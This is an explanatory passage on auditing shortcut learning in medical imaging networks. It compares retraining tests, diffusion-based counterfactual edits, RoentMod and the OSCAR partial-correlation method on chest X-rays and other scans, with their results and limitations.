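In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained one network on chest X-rays in which almost all the women and almost none of the men had a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and another on balanced data. A classifier could predict sex from the internal features with an AUROC of 0.924 for the skewed network and 0.909 for the balanced one. An auditor using this test would have flagged both, though the balanced network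 did far better on women without an effusion and men with one. With a different network design the gap was wider, 0.877 against 0.758, but no obvious threshold separates a harmless network from a harmful one.

A failure to predict the hospital from a network's features is more informative, because the network can't use information that its features don't contain. However, a simple classifier may miss some of the information they do contain. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit that combines several kinds of shortcut detection, notes that traces of a bias can persist after attempts to remove it from the features.

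### Retraining with more or less of a cue

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed the shortcut test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* to deal with these false alarms. They gave a network two outputs that share all the earlier layers, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age. During training, they multiplied the age output's corrections to the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes those layers learn more about age, and a negative one makes them discard that information.

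With 25 factors and five random starts for each, they had 125 networks. For each, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could read age from the features and how much the rate of correct diagnoses varied with age. If a network's reliance on age causes the uneven results, networks that contain less about age should treat old and young patients more equally. A negative correlation in the table indicates this pattern:

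| Diagnosis and training data | Mean age gap between patients with and without it | Correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, gap widened on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 | <0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced by age | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

For effusion, the test responded as it should when the researchers strengthened or removed the link with age. It also showed that the amount of age information in a network is misleading on its own. Among networks from which age could be predicted equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on skewed data.

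Brown and colleagues present acne as a case where the test correctly rules out a suspected shortcut. The network contained a good deal of information about age and missed more acne in older patients, but varying the amount of that information had no consistent effect. They suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that there were too few examples to learn from. They may be right, but the correlation of −0.177 is not much weaker than the −0.224 they treated as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Only the effusion correlation passed the usual significance threshold, and testing a few dozen more networks might have changed the result for acne.

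The test can also mislead when some groups of patients are small or when the factor barely changes how much information about age the network contains. It detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength. Because the test defines a shortcut by unequal results between groups of patients, a network could pass it for age and still fail at a new hospital for another reason.

### Editing the suspected cue

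Researchers can't take out a patient's pacemaker just to test whether a network's score changes. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to remove it from the X-ray instead. The method uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic images by removing noise a little at a time. It adds some noise to the X-ray and then removes the noise, while a separate classifier steers each step towards an image without a pacemaker. A penalty keeps the result close to the original, and an automatically generated mask confines the changes to a small area.

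The auditor then runs the network on both versions and compares the scores. To check the method, Weng and colleagues trained networks on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images had the cue. Removing the cue should change the scores most for networks trained at 100% and least for those trained at 50%. They applied the audit to pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and to rulers in skin photographs.

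The audit can give a false alarm if the edit changes more than the cue. For example, an image generator trained mostly on images of drains beside collapsed lungs might make the lung look partly re-expanded when it erases the drain. The audit can also miss a shortcut if the edit leaves a faint trace that the network still detects. Because the mask is meant for cues in a small area, the method is less suited to a hospital-specific pattern that covers the whole X-ray.

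*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds diseases to X-rays instead of removing devices from them. An auditor types a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", and the program edits that finding into a real X-ray. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, but the set included no unedited X-rays for comparison. For six conditions, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of images. It was present in only 76% of images for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two conditions.

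Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing networks on the edited images. In all four, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Ark+, a foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. They conclude that these networks use signs of one disease as a shortcut to another.

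Some of that is probably a false alarm. The edits often enlarged the heart as a side effect, in 35% to 50% of images for most prompts and in 92% when the prompt was edema. A network that raised its score for an enlarged heart in those images was right. Some diseases also occur together, and a radiologist who sees fluid in the lungs has reason to look harder at the heart. A higher score for a hernia after edema is added is harder to justify.

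A fairer audit would compare the change in each score with how often radiologists see the extra finding in the edited images. Cooke and colleagues did this for a network they had retrained on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. Most of the unwanted links disappeared, but the network tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, because every edited image had contained only one disease.

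### Cues that people cannot see

Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't, so an auditor has no visible feature to look for in a heatmap or erase from the image. Achara and colleagues propose an audit called OSCAR, which requires the auditor to name the attribute but not to know how it appears. It compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict sex, and a reference network trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex.

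OSCAR divides every test image into the same regions and uses saliency maps to rank the regions by importance to each network. It then takes the median rank of each region across all images. If the audited network and the sex network rank the regions alike, they may be using the same evidence. But they could also agree because both look at the middle of the chest, as any network would. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that the reference network explains:

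partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √[(1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)]

Here *r*₁ is the correlation between the audited network and the sex network, and *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the reference network's correlations with those two networks. If *r*₁ is 0.8, *r*₂ is 0.6 and *r*₃ is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.72, so most of the agreement remains.

For the skewed effusion networks, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network's design and how the researchers divided the images. It fell towards zero as they added more women without an effusion and more men with one. The correlation was 0.89 for a network trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from similarly skewed brain scans.

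In chest X-rays, the regions behind the correlation were scattered across the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the shadow of breast tissue, but they caution that this is a human interpretation and may not match how the network works. When they reduced the weight of the suspect regions, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients rose only from 26% to 30% in one network and fell slightly in another, possibly because effusions don't always appear in the same place, so suppressing a region can remove signs of disease along with the shortcut.

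OSCAR depends on the quality of its saliency maps and on the images being aligned with one another. It can miss a shortcut that the network uses for only a small group of patients. It can also falsely report a shortcut if two networks use the same region for different reasons and the reference network does not account for this.

An auditor could replace sex with the hospital, but would then need images with and without the disease from each hospital to train the reference network. The early COVID-19 collections had no such images, so an auditor would have needed new data to use OSCAR on the networks trained on those collections.
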